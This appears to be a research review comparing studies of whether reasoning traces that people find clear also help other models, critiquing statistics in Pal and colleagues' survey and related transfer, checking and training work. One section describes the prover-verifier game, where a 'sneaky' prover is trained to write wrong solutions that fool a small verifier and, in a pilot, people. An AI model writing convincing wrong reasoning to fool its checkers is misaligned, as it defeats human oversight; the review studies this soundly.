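The appendix to Pal and colleagues' paper reports that every comparison between two sources used 375 pairs of ratings. The 15 participants each saw five examples and had to rank all four traces, so they probably rated every source on each example. That would give 75 ratings per source and 75 pairs in which one person rated two sources on the same example, a fifth of the reported number.

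Pal and colleagues don't explain the number 375, but it may come from 15 × 5 × 5. That would mean pairing each of a participant's five ratings of one source with all five of that participant's ratings of another, including ratings of different questions.

If this is right, the average gaps are still correct, because the average difference over a participant's 25 pairs equals the difference between that participant's two average ratings. But the p-values would be too small, because the Wilcoxon signed-rank test treats each pair as separate evidence, and using each rating five times adds no new evidence.

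Even 75 would be too many, because ratings from one person are not independent. Someone who dislikes terse writing will mark down a terse source on all five examples. Pandita and Welty (2026) argue in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that evaluations need to model such differences between raters. They add that this is impossible with many datasets because the data don't show which ratings came from the same person.

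The simplest remedy is to calculate one average gap per participant and test those 15 numbers. A paired t-test on 15 people gives p below 0.05 when

average gap ÷ (SD ÷ √15) > 2.14

where SD is the standard deviation of the gap from one participant to another. Pal and colleagues don't publish this figure, but the formula shows how large it could be before each gap stopped being significant.

| Comparison | Average gap | Largest SD at which the gap is significant |
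|---|---|---|
| Ensemble picked by GPT-OSS, over GPT-OSS (clarity) | 1.58 | 2.85 |
| DAPO, over GPT-OSS (clarity) | 1.16 | 2.09 |
| DAPO, over ensemble picked by DAPO (clarity) | 0.85 | 1.53 |
| Ensemble picked by GPT-OSS, over DAPO (clarity) | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble picked by DAPO, over GPT-OSS (clarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble picked by DAPO, over GPT-OSS (ease) | 0.12 | 0.22 |

An SD of around 1 would be unsurprising on a five-point scale. With that SD, the gaps above one point would easily be distinguishable from noise, and the gap of 0.85 probably would be too, but the gaps of 0.41, 0.31 and 0.12 would not.

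The smallest gaps could come from very few people. If each source received 75 ratings, an average gap of 0.12 is nine scale points in total. One participant who rated GPT-OSS two points lower on all five examples would account for ten points. The gap of 1.58 is about 118 points, which would take at least twelve such participants.

Pal and colleagues' tests give conflicting results for the small gaps. In the main text, they describe one ensemble as similar to GPT-OSS, with a p-value of 1.0. This must be the ensemble picked by DAPO, because they report a significant difference for the other. In the appendix, they mark the same ensemble's clarity advantage of 0.31 as significant at p < 0.001. The main text uses independent t-tests with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. This is more cautious, but independent t-tests also ignore who gave which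 rating.

The large gaps are therefore good evidence that these participants found some sources clearer than others, at least on the survey's ten questions. There is no statistical evidence that the preference for DAPO and for the ensemble picked by GPT-OSS was due to who happened to take part.

### Other explanations for the pattern

A real preference still leaves open what people preferred, and whether the same thing made models agree.

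Trace length could explain part of the correlation. Pal and colleagues ran GPT-OSS at low reasoning effort, so its traces were probably short, and they did not control for length in the survey. A short trace can leave out intermediate results, which makes it harder for a person to follow and gives each receiving model more chances to calculate differently. In that case, length would partly reflect completeness, and the link between clarity and consistency would be genuine. But long traces can also be harder to read. Roytburg and colleagues count length, repeated steps and changes of strategy against a trace's legibility, and cite research showing that wordy text takes more mental effort to read. Without the lengths of the rated traces, it is hard to know which effect was larger.

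Formatting could have influenced people without affecting the models much. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, the experiment on six reasoning formats described earlier, found that participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts. With those formats, they more often mistook correct reasoning for faulty reasoning. They also reported high trust but little willingness to check. If one of Pal and colleagues' sources used a more appealing layout, its ratings could have risen for reasons unrelated to consistency, and with only four sources, ratings and consistency could easily have correlated by chance.

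The style of a particular model is harder to separate from the results, because the ratings split between DAPO's writing and GPT-OSS's. Models can write very differently without differing in accuracy. *Learning to Reason* (2025) reports that medium-sized models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces did about as well on mathematics as those trained on GPT-OSS's, but the two groups differed in how much they wrote. Participants could have been reacting to a similar contrast in style. However, this explanation rests on the same four points. Two of the six possible top pairs of sources separate DAPO's writing from GPT-OSS's, so the split would occur by chance one time in three.

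Another possible cause is that the ensembles select predictable sentences, since conventional phrasing may be easy both for people to read and for models to continue. This can't explain the ratings alone, because people liked only one of the two ensembles, but it might matter if GPT-OSS and DAPO tend to select different kinds of sentence.

The ensembles also have an advantage in consistency that is unrelated to clarity. Pal and colleagues found that two models agree more often when one of them helped produce the trace. The five receivers form ten pairs. When a single receiver wrote the trace, four of those pairs include the writer. For either ensemble in the survey, seven pairs include at least one of the two writers, and nine include a writer or the picker. This could help explain why the ensemble picked by GPT-OSS was more consistent than a single model's traces, but not why people preferred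 it to the ensemble picked by DAPO, which had the same advantage.

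## What does a model take from another model's reasoning?

A receiver can match a provider's answer by copying it from the trace, continuing a half-finished calculation, or ignoring the trace and solving the problem itself. Clarity should matter most when the receiver continues the provider's work. If the receiver merely copies the answer, a link between clarity ratings and transfer would be weak evidence that clear reasoning is easier for models to use.

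### Copying answers and continuing the work

Cheng and colleagues separated these possibilities by splitting each trace into ten parts of roughly equal length and giving receivers the first part, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. For each fragment, they either closed the reasoning and made the receiver answer at once (the forced mode) or left it open so the receiver could reason further before answering (the free mode).

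Suppose the kidney trace stops after "Dividing gives 40". A forced receiver would probably answer 40, the last result in the calculation. A free receiver could continue the calculation, multiply by 0.85 because the patient is a woman, and answer 34.

The providers were GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The four receivers were weaker models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000, the providers solved 70–84% of the problems on their own and the receivers solved 16–46%.

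Receivers given complete traces scored almost as high as the providers. Averaged over both modes, they scored 0.17 percentage points lower on AIME and 0.46 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test with ten options per question. The gap was 3.63 points on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid of houses and their occupants' attributes.

The fragments show that forced receivers on AIME were mostly copying the answer. In cases where the provider was right and the receiver was right at some point, Cheng and colleagues found that 94.5% of forced receivers' first correct answers came when or after the correct number appeared in the trace. The four receivers also improved almost in step despite their different abilities, as they would if they all needed the same number to appear.

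In the free mode, 88% of first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the trace. This figure overstates how much the traces helped, because it includes problems the receivers could solve without one. Cheng and colleagues therefore examined 494 cases in which the receiver failed without a trace but succeeded with a fragment that didn't yet contain the answer. In 235 of them, the fragment mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases. In 234, it already contained intermediate results, and the other 25 were mixed or unclear. A model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

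These 494 cases are the most relevant to clarity because the receiver had no answer to copy, and a human reader would probably also appreciate an early, explicit statement of the approach.

The other two tests gave different results. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct forced answers came before the trace stated the answer. The receivers' scores already differed before they saw any of the trace, and their ranking stayed fairly stable for much of it, so they evidently relied heavily on their own knowledge. With ten options, some correct answers would also be lucky guesses.

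On ZebraLogic, 40.1% of first correct forced answers came before the trace stated the complete solution. The receivers may still have been copying, because they can copy a grid piece by piece. On average, forced receivers first got the grid right after 82.8% of its cells had appeared in the trace. Free receivers did so after only 37.7%, so they must have worked out much of the rest.

The ZebraLogic result suggests a problem with Pal and colleagues' consistency scores. Their receivers answered directly from traces in which the stated answer had been removed but the calculations leading up to it remained. Part of the rise in consistency from 25% to 66% may therefore come from receivers finishing a nearly complete calculation.

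Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement between receivers is a good sign that a fragment contains enough reasoning. They simulated stopping the provider as soon as the receivers agreed and using the answer they agreed on. For forced receivers on AIME, accuracy was 27 percentage points below the provider's own when two receivers had to agree, 12 points below when all four had to agree, and 1.5 points above when all four had to give the same answer on two successive fragments.

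The stricter rule, which required agreement to last for two fragments, worked mainly because the answer had usually appeared by then. The trace had already stated the correct number in 92% of these lasting agreements, compared with about 67% of the four receivers' first agreements. High consistency on a problem like this can simply mean that every receiver has found the same number.

### How transfer utility works

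Roytburg and colleagues designed transfer utility to measure how much a trace helps another model as more of it is revealed. They gave 12 reasoning models the same 7,033 problems, which produced the 84,396 traces. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT (the US law school admission test). The receivers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, two small models not trained in reasoning. Each receiver was shown the opening of a correct trace, extended three sentences at a time, and could write up to 1,024 tokens of its own before answering. The set-up is therefore close to Cheng and colleagues' free mode.

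The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the receivers' average accuracy over 50 evenly spaced marks along the trace:

first-order transfer utility = (1/50) × Σ μ(x), for x = 2, 4, 6, …, 100

Here μ(x) is the proportion of correct answers after the first x% of the trace, averaged over a provider's traces and over the two receivers.

Suppose a weak model gets a problem wrong until it has seen 60% of the trace, and right from then on. It is right at 21 of the 50 marks (60%, 62%, 64% and so on up to 100%), so the score is 21/50, or 0.42. If the trace had made the solution obvious by the 20% mark, the model would have been right at 41 marks and the score would have been 0.82.

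A trace that opened with the answer could score close to 1 without containing any reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues added a second score partly to catch this:

second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) ÷ log 50

Here h(x) is the proportion of a provider's traces on which the weak model first answers correctly at mark x. The sum is the entropy of these first successes, which measures how widely they are spread over the marks. If the first success always comes at the same mark, the score is 0. If it comes at 30% for half of the traces and at 60% for the other half, the score is log 2 ÷ log 50, or 0.18. If the first successes are spread evenly over all 50 marks, the score is 1.

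The second-order score counts only the first success in each trace. Roytburg and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that useful information arrives evenly through a trace, but a provider could also score near 1 if each trace made the solution obvious in a single sentence, as long as that sentence came at a different place each time. The first-order score is more useful here, so "transfer utility" below refers to it.

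### Longer traces helped weak models more

Longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility. The rank correlation was +0.68 across the 36 combinations of model and test, and between 0.69 and 0.83 within each test. The table shows seven of the 12 models on MATH. The last column leaves out every fragment in which a detector found the correct answer.

| Provider | Accuracy | Average tokens | Transfer utility | Without leaked answers |
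|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 593 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model overall and wrote the shortest traces on MATH, but it ranked 11th of the 12 models for transfer utility. A strong model can skip steps that a weaker model needs when it uses the trace. Since people complain about long, repetitive traces, this result makes a simple link between clarity and transfer less likely.

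The correlation of −0.39 between a provider's accuracy and its transfer utility is less convincing. Roytburg and colleagues give it a narrow confidence interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, but they calculated the interval by resampling traces from the same 12 models, so it doesn't show how much the correlation might change with different models.

The correlation also combines three tests of different difficulty. The providers averaged 83% accuracy on MATH and 50% on GPQA, while average transfer utility was lower on MATH (0.45) than on GPQA (0.55), where a weak model can guess from four options. Combining these tests produces a negative correlation even if accuracy and transfer utility are unrelated within each one. When calculated for each test from the published figures, the correlation is about −0.25 on MATH, −0.14 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. None of these is statistically significant, which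 with 12 models would require a correlation stronger than about −0.59.

There is therefore little evidence that more accurate models write less useful traces, and the conflict with Pal and colleagues' results is smaller than the pooled figure suggests. GPT-OSS-120B's low score seems to have more to do with its brevity than with its accuracy.

### Is transfer utility more than length and leaked answers?

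Roytburg and colleagues argue that length doesn't fully explain their ranking. They used linear regression to subtract the part of each score that length predicts, and found that the remainders still correlated with the original scores at 0.73. This sounds reassuring, but the remainders from a linear regression always correlate with the original scores at

√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the scores and length. With r = 0.685, the result is 0.73, and it would be the same if the remainders were pure noise. (The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for rank correlations.) On MATH and GPQA separately, where length was a stronger predictor, the figures were only 0.41 and 0.44.

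Roytburg and colleagues' check for leaked answers is more informative. They used a detector, which found the correct answer in 84% of the MATH traces and 98% of the others, typically almost nine tenths of the way through. They then recalculated transfer utility using only the fragments without the answer. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on the LSAT. However, the detector missed about a quarter of the stated answers in a hand-labelled sample from MATH.

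Correcting for stated answers lowered Kimi-K2-Thinking's rank the most, from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Much of its apparent helpfulness came from stating the answer. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B ranked first on all three tests after the correction. GPT-OSS-120B stayed near the bottom on MATH and GPQA, so its low rank there was not just a result of other models stating the answer more often.

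The providers that ranked highest on correct traces also tended to rank highest on traces that reached the wrong answer, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.81. This suggests that high-scoring providers did more than make their answers easy to copy, since otherwise their wrong traces should have misled receivers the most. Receivers still did much worse with wrong traces. For example, Phi-3-Mini's average on MATH fell from 0.53 to 0.19. Some of the wrong traces may have been unfinished rather than mistaken, because Roytburg and colleagues limited each provider to 8,192 tokens.

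The ranking doesn't seem to depend on very weak receivers either. The ranking with Llama-3.3-70B as the receiver correlated with the Phi-3-Mini ranking at 0.92 on a sample of 151 MATH problems and at 0.81 on GPQA. This weakens the suggestion, from small differences in Pal and colleagues' results, that strong and weak models need different kinds of trace.

### Can weak models check these traces?

People usually read AI reasoning to judge it rather than to continue it. Roytburg and colleagues tested three weak models on a similar task, asking them whether complete traces were correct. Some incorrect traces contained the reasoning models' own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced others by rewriting correct traces to include a mistake and carrying it through to the final answer.

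The clearest results were for mathematics. When Phi-3-Mini checked traces with inserted errors, its precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong) correlated at 0.90 with the provider's transfer utility. The correlation was still 0.84 after controlling for length, which is better evidence that transfer utility measures more than length. For errors the models made themselves, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.48 after the same adjustment. With only 11 providers in this experiment, 0.48 could easily be due to chance.

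GPT-OSS-120B's natural errors were especially hard to spot. When Phi-3-Mini checked that model's traces, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of wrong traces caught, was 0.83 on inserted errors but 0.47 on natural ones. On DeepSeek-R1's traces, the scores were 0.90 and 0.85.

The pattern was weaker in other tests. On LSAT traces with inserted errors, higher transfer utility was associated with better precision, but Phi-3-Mini didn't catch a larger share of the errors. On GPQA, no benefit remained after controlling for length. Phi-3-Mini was barely better than chance at judging those traces, probably because it lacked the needed scientific knowledge. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than chance on MATH traces with inserted errors, and it caught fewer of those errors in traces from providers with higher transfer utility.

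A trace can therefore help readers check the reasoning when they can verify each step from the text alone, but it helps much less when checking requires facts they don't know. All the checkers here were models, so these results don't show whether the same pattern holds for people.

### What reward models can say about human judgment

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores each output. Many reward models learn from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the one they prefer. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether two of these, one from the Allen Institute for AI and one from the company Skywork, gave higher scores to reasoning traces that help weak models.

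The scores of two reward models that predict preferences had correlations of −0.30 and −0.26 with transfer utility across all traces. On the 1,761 problems that every provider had solved, the correlations shrank to −0.09 and −0.08. A third reward model, which scores individual steps instead, also showed almost no correlation.

These results suggest that training a model to score well on a preference-based reward model won't reliably make its reasoning more useful to weaker models. They don't show that human clarity ratings are unrelated to transfer. People choosing between two answers may care about correctness, tone and completeness as well as clarity, and a reward model only approximates their choices. The reward model may also have been trained mostly on finished answers, which can be very different from raw reasoning.

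The correlation of −0.09 is too imprecise to rule out a modest relationship. Even if the 36 combinations of model and test were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.25. Skywork's reward model also gave higher scores to providers with high second-order transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.44 on the problems that everyone solved. Those providers mostly wrote short traces, so it may have been responding to length.

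Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers. They acknowledge that legibility to weak models may differ from legibility to people, and recommend comparing their scores with the experiences of real users.

### How much depends on the particular models

Transfer can depend on how similar the model providing the reasoning is to the model receiving it. *CoT-X* (2025) presents a way to compress reasoning traces before passing them on, and tests it on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. The experiment used all 64 pairings of eight models, four from the DeepSeek-R1 family and four from the Qwen3 family. Transfer was stronger within each family than between them. DeepSeek traces worked better for Qwen receivers than Qwen traces did for DeepSeek receivers.

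*CoT-X* attributes the better transfer within model families to compatible ways of writing and using reasoning. Some of the largest gains from compression came between families, perhaps because rewriting a trace removed some of the original model's style. But the compressed traces kept their conclusions, so the receiving model could have copied the answers. The asymmetry between families may also reflect ability, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by more than 40 percentage points when each worked alone.

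In a cleaner comparison, Roytburg and colleagues replaced Phi-3-Mini with a stronger receiver, Qwen2.5-14B, and measured how much each provider's transfer utility rose. On the sample of MATH problems, it rose by 0.33 on average for the four providers they classed as Qwen-based and by 0.24 for the other eight. The difference was smaller on GPQA, where the rises were 0.17 and 0.13.

The model family that wrote the reasoning could have influenced Pal and colleagues' consistency scores. Four of their five models, all except GPT-OSS, are built on Qwen models. The ensemble that people liked best was highly consistent, and all its sentences came from two of the Qwen-based models. GPT-OSS wrote all or part of the two sources with low consistency. The receiving models may have agreed more when the reasoning resembled their own writing, and that resemblance has no obvious connection with what a person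 finds clear.

In Hong and Roth's prediction experiment, the gap between 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and 18.2 for other models' answers may reflect how hard each model's answers are for the judge to predict, as well as what is specific to Llama's reasoning. The full results, in percentage points, allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning from | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
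|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each column shows the gains in predicting one model's answers. A model's own reasoning always helped most, but it beat the average of the other two by only 3.1 points for Llama, 1.5 for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen. Mistral's reasoning improved predictions of the other models' answers more than predictions of Mistral's own. The gain specific to a model's own reasoning is therefore smaller than the gap between 24.0 and 18.2.

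Much of the shared benefit may come from an omission in the judge's prompt. The version Hong and Roth published contains the questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage the questions were about. Reasoning that quotes or paraphrases the passage would supply facts missing from the prompt, whichever model wrote the reasoning.

The judge gained far more from a stiff sentence that quoted the passage than from a smoother one that paraphrased it. When Hong and Roth inserted the passage's most influential sentence into a fixed template, the judge's predictions improved by between 9.9 and 16.9 points. When GPT-4o-mini turned the same kind of evidence into a more fluent explanation, they improved by only 1.7 to 2.4 points. The rewritten versions were slightly shorter and may have lost useful details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluency.

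## Do other studies find that clear reasoning helps models?

Pal and colleagues found that people tended to prefer reasoning that led other models to agree. But when researchers at Arizona State University trained models on reasoning traces, the models mostly learned best from the traces that people found hardest to follow. Other groups have trained models to write reasoning that a second model can check or continue, and this also seems to make the reasoning easier to read. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the second model receives the reasoning in a different way in each study.

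### The traces people liked least were the best training data

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether a reasoning trace has to make sense to people to improve a model. They fine-tuned small models, or trained them further, on worked examples that each contained a question, a reasoning trace and the correct answer.

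The questions came from CoTemp QA, a test about events that overlap in time. A model reads a list of dated statements about someone's career and has to say, for instance, which other employer the person worked for during a particular job. There were 3,798 training questions and 950 test questions. The researchers compared four kinds of trace:

- Raw traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer.
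- Summaries condensed the raw traces to under 100 words. GPT-4o-mini wrote them.
- Explanations, also by GPT-4o-mini, described how R1 had reached its answer.
- Template traces came from a simple program. Each one names the type of overlap in the question and then quotes the statement or statements that contain the answer.

Raw R1 traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases (Llama 1B, Llama 8B and Qwen3-1.7B), but not for Qwen3-8B. Template traces did worst of the four kinds for every model.

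The researchers then recruited people through the website Prolific, planning for 25 for each kind of trace. Each participant read five examples with only one kind of trace, rated each trace from 1 to 5, and answered three questions at the end about how taxing the task had been.

| Statement or question | Raw R1 | Summary | Explanation | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
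| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
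| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Raw traces did worst on every measure. Template traces had the highest ratings and the lowest mental demand, but summaries and explanations took less effort.

Bhambri and colleagues compared the groups' ratings with the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs each person in one group with each person in the other and counts the pairs that go against the overall trend, with ties counting as half. Two groups of 25 make 625 pairs, so a U of about 312 means no difference and a U of 0 means no overlap. For raw against template traces, U was between 161 and 178.5 on the four rating scales, with p-values of 0.00022 or less. People clearly preferred templates overall, but in more than a quarter of the pairs, again counting ties as half, the person who read raw traces gave the higher rating.

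The paper's introduction mentions 125 participants in five groups, but the rest of the paper describes 100 in four. The fifth group may have seen deliberately incorrect templates, but the paper gives no ratings for these.

The paper also calls the figures in the table medians, but they can't be. Each participant answered the workload questions once, with a whole number, and the median of 25 whole numbers is a whole number. Most of the figures can't be averages of 25 people's answers either, because those would be multiples of 0.04. The figures in the first three columns would fit averages of 26, 23 and 24 people, so the groups may not have been the planned size.

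Some of the workload tests are also doubtful. For frustration, the main text gives a U of 176.5 and the appendix gives 102.5, with the same p-value of 0.013. For mental demand, raw traces scored 4.65 and explanations 2.92, a gap that should be easy to detect with groups of this size, yet the reported difference was not significant (p = 0.21). The workload p-values therefore deserve little weight. The ratings are more trustworthy because raw traces scored at least 1.1 points below templates on all six statements.

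### What made the raw traces better training data?

The raw and template traces differ in much more than clarity. One question is about which position the French politician Gilbert Collard held while he was a member of the European Parliament. R1's trace goes through his other jobs and compares their dates, discusses whether party membership counts as a position, and suggests that some of the listed jobs are data errors. The template trace gives the relation as "during" and quotes the statement that Collard was general secretary from November 2018 to 2022.

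The template is easy to follow because it contains almost nothing except the location of the answer. It omits the comparison of dates, which is the main reasoning the question requires. Participants still rated templates higher than R1's much fuller traces for having no major gaps (4.72 versus 3.33).

A model that learns to imitate the template has to pick the right statement in one step, while a model that learns to imitate R1 can compare the dates one at a time in writing before answering. The raw traces may have been both better training data and harder to read because they contained more steps. None of the four kinds of trace was both thorough and well organized, so the experiment can't show whether poor readability itself helped.

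*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, gives another reason not to blame clarity. They fine-tuned some models on correct templates, some on incorrect ones, and others on questions and answers alone. The incorrect templates named the wrong relation and quoted the wrong statement but still came with the right answer. Besides CoTemp QA, they used MARCO, a set of real search queries with passages to answer them from, and bAbI, a set of simple reading exercises. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each fine-tuned model answered correctly.

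| Test and model | No trace | Correct template | Incorrect template |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

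In five of the seven rows, training on correct templates gave worse results than training with no trace. Templates were poor training material, so almost any useful trace would have beaten them. The fact that R1's traces did is therefore weak evidence about the value of clarity.

Correct templates beat incorrect ones in four of the seven rows. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the form of a trace and the right answer without connecting them. In models trained on incorrect templates, they also found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers, and concluded that the two were independent. That conclusion is too strong, because one of the two results was fairly close to significance (p ≈ 0.09), and failing to find a link doesn't prove that none exists.

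A revised version of the earlier paper also includes the user study. The ratings are identical, so the two papers provide one set of human evidence. Like Pal and colleagues' study, the user study compares only four kinds of trace.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend separating the reasoning that trains models from the explanations that users read. Their results support this advice for raw traces from a model like R1, but they don't show that a clearer trace with the same content would train models less well.

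### Training solutions for a weaker reader

The best evidence that writing for a model can also help people predates all these studies. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, a method they describe in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They wanted solutions to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: the model's solutions are correct, and the checker accepts them.
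- Soundness: the checker rejects every incorrect solution, even one written to deceive it.

The training is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. Both are from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used roughly a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then trained in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, and as a "sneaky" prover, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates as convincing. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's next round of training, so that the same trick is less likely to work again.

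The researchers compared this method on school mathematics problems with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Ordinary training produced the most accurate model, but its solutions became long, included several ways of solving each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

The researchers measured legibility by giving 75 paid contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Excluding four who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgments. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimized ones. People became faster and more accurate with the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they were as good at judging its solutions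 as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics.

According to OpenAI, this raised the model's accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone did. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

This experiment has two advantages over the rating studies for testing whether clarity and transfer go together. The researchers changed the reasoning to suit a model and then measured the effect on people, so they didn't have to rely on a correlation across a few sources. They also measured what people could do with a solution instead of how clear it seemed. However, the small model judged solutions rather than continuing them, and most adults could check the problems given enough time.

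The size of the verifier also mattered. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than usual, and a verifier as large as the prover never became harder to fool. In both cases, the prover's solutions read badly. The researchers didn't tune every setting for these sizes, so they can't rule out a technical cause. Still, the result suggests that a model has to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak, to stand in for a human reader.

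Solutions that fooled the verifier may have fooled people too. As training went on, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them. One solution from late in training multiplies three by five to get Shawna's age, 15, but the problem says she is three times as old as a three-year-old. The later steps are consistent with this mistake.

The evidence for this effect in people is weak. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning should have made the contractors better at spotting errors, but fatigue could explain why they got worse.

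To avoid the legibility tax, the researchers also suggested having one model solve the problem without regard for readability and training another to make the solution readable. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only for correctness, then train a translator to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. The translator is trained to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong.

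The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems. Accuracy was 56.9% after translation, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a model trained with the ordinary game. The last figure probably overstates how much accuracy the ordinary game loses, because Kim and Lee used a fairly weak model, Llama-2-7B, and acknowledge that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured during training, but they didn't test them on people.

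With translation, one text doesn't have to serve both purposes. But a clear translation, like the summaries that AI companies show users, reveals little about the reasoning behind the answer.

### Rewarding reasoning that other models can continue

More recent methods reward a model when others can carry on from its reasoning. This is closer to transfer as Pal and colleagues measure it. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, call their version REMUL. A "speaker" model writes a trace, and the researchers cut it off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three "listener" models continue each fragment to an answer. The speaker's reward is

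reward = number of listener answers that match the speaker's own answer

With three listeners and three fragments, this score ranges from 0 to 9. A match counts even if both answers are wrong, so the score trains the speaker for consistency rather than transfer accuracy. The full REMUL method therefore adds a separate training stage that uses correct answers and leaves the reasoning text out of the calculation.

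The researchers trained the speaker, Qwen3-14B, on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested it on four other sets of problems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored the legibility of the speaker's traces using Emmons and colleagues' instructions. The table gives these scores out of 100, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| Speaker's training | BBEH | ZebraLogic | MuSR | FOLIO | Average legibility | Average accuracy |
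|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 51.3% |
| Listener agreement only | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 48.1% |
| Correctness only | 88.7 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 54.0% |
| Both in one reward | 92.6 | 93.5 | 94.4 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 49.8% |
| Full REMUL | 92.1 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 92.8 | 94.1 | 53.0% |

Training for listener agreement alone gave the most legible traces on average and on three of the four tests, but it also gave the lowest accuracy. Full REMUL gave the most legible traces only on ZebraLogic, and on FOLIO it scored slightly below the untrained model. Training only for correctness gave the highest accuracy but the least legible traces.

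These results weakly support Pal and colleagues' finding that clarity is more closely associated with consistency than with accuracy. The differences are small. If the scores are the usual 0-to-4 ratings rescaled, the 1.5-point gain from listener agreement is only 0.06 points on the original scale. The traces were also rated by a model rather than by people, and a model judge may favour the same features that help model listeners.

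Other changes in the traces suggest that the improvement was real. On average, full REMUL used fewer phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on", which usually mark a change of direction, on all four tests. Its output was also 1% to 8% shorter on three of the four. These small reductions hardly conflict with Roytburg and colleagues' finding that longer traces help weak models more, because trace lengths in that study differed several-fold between providers.

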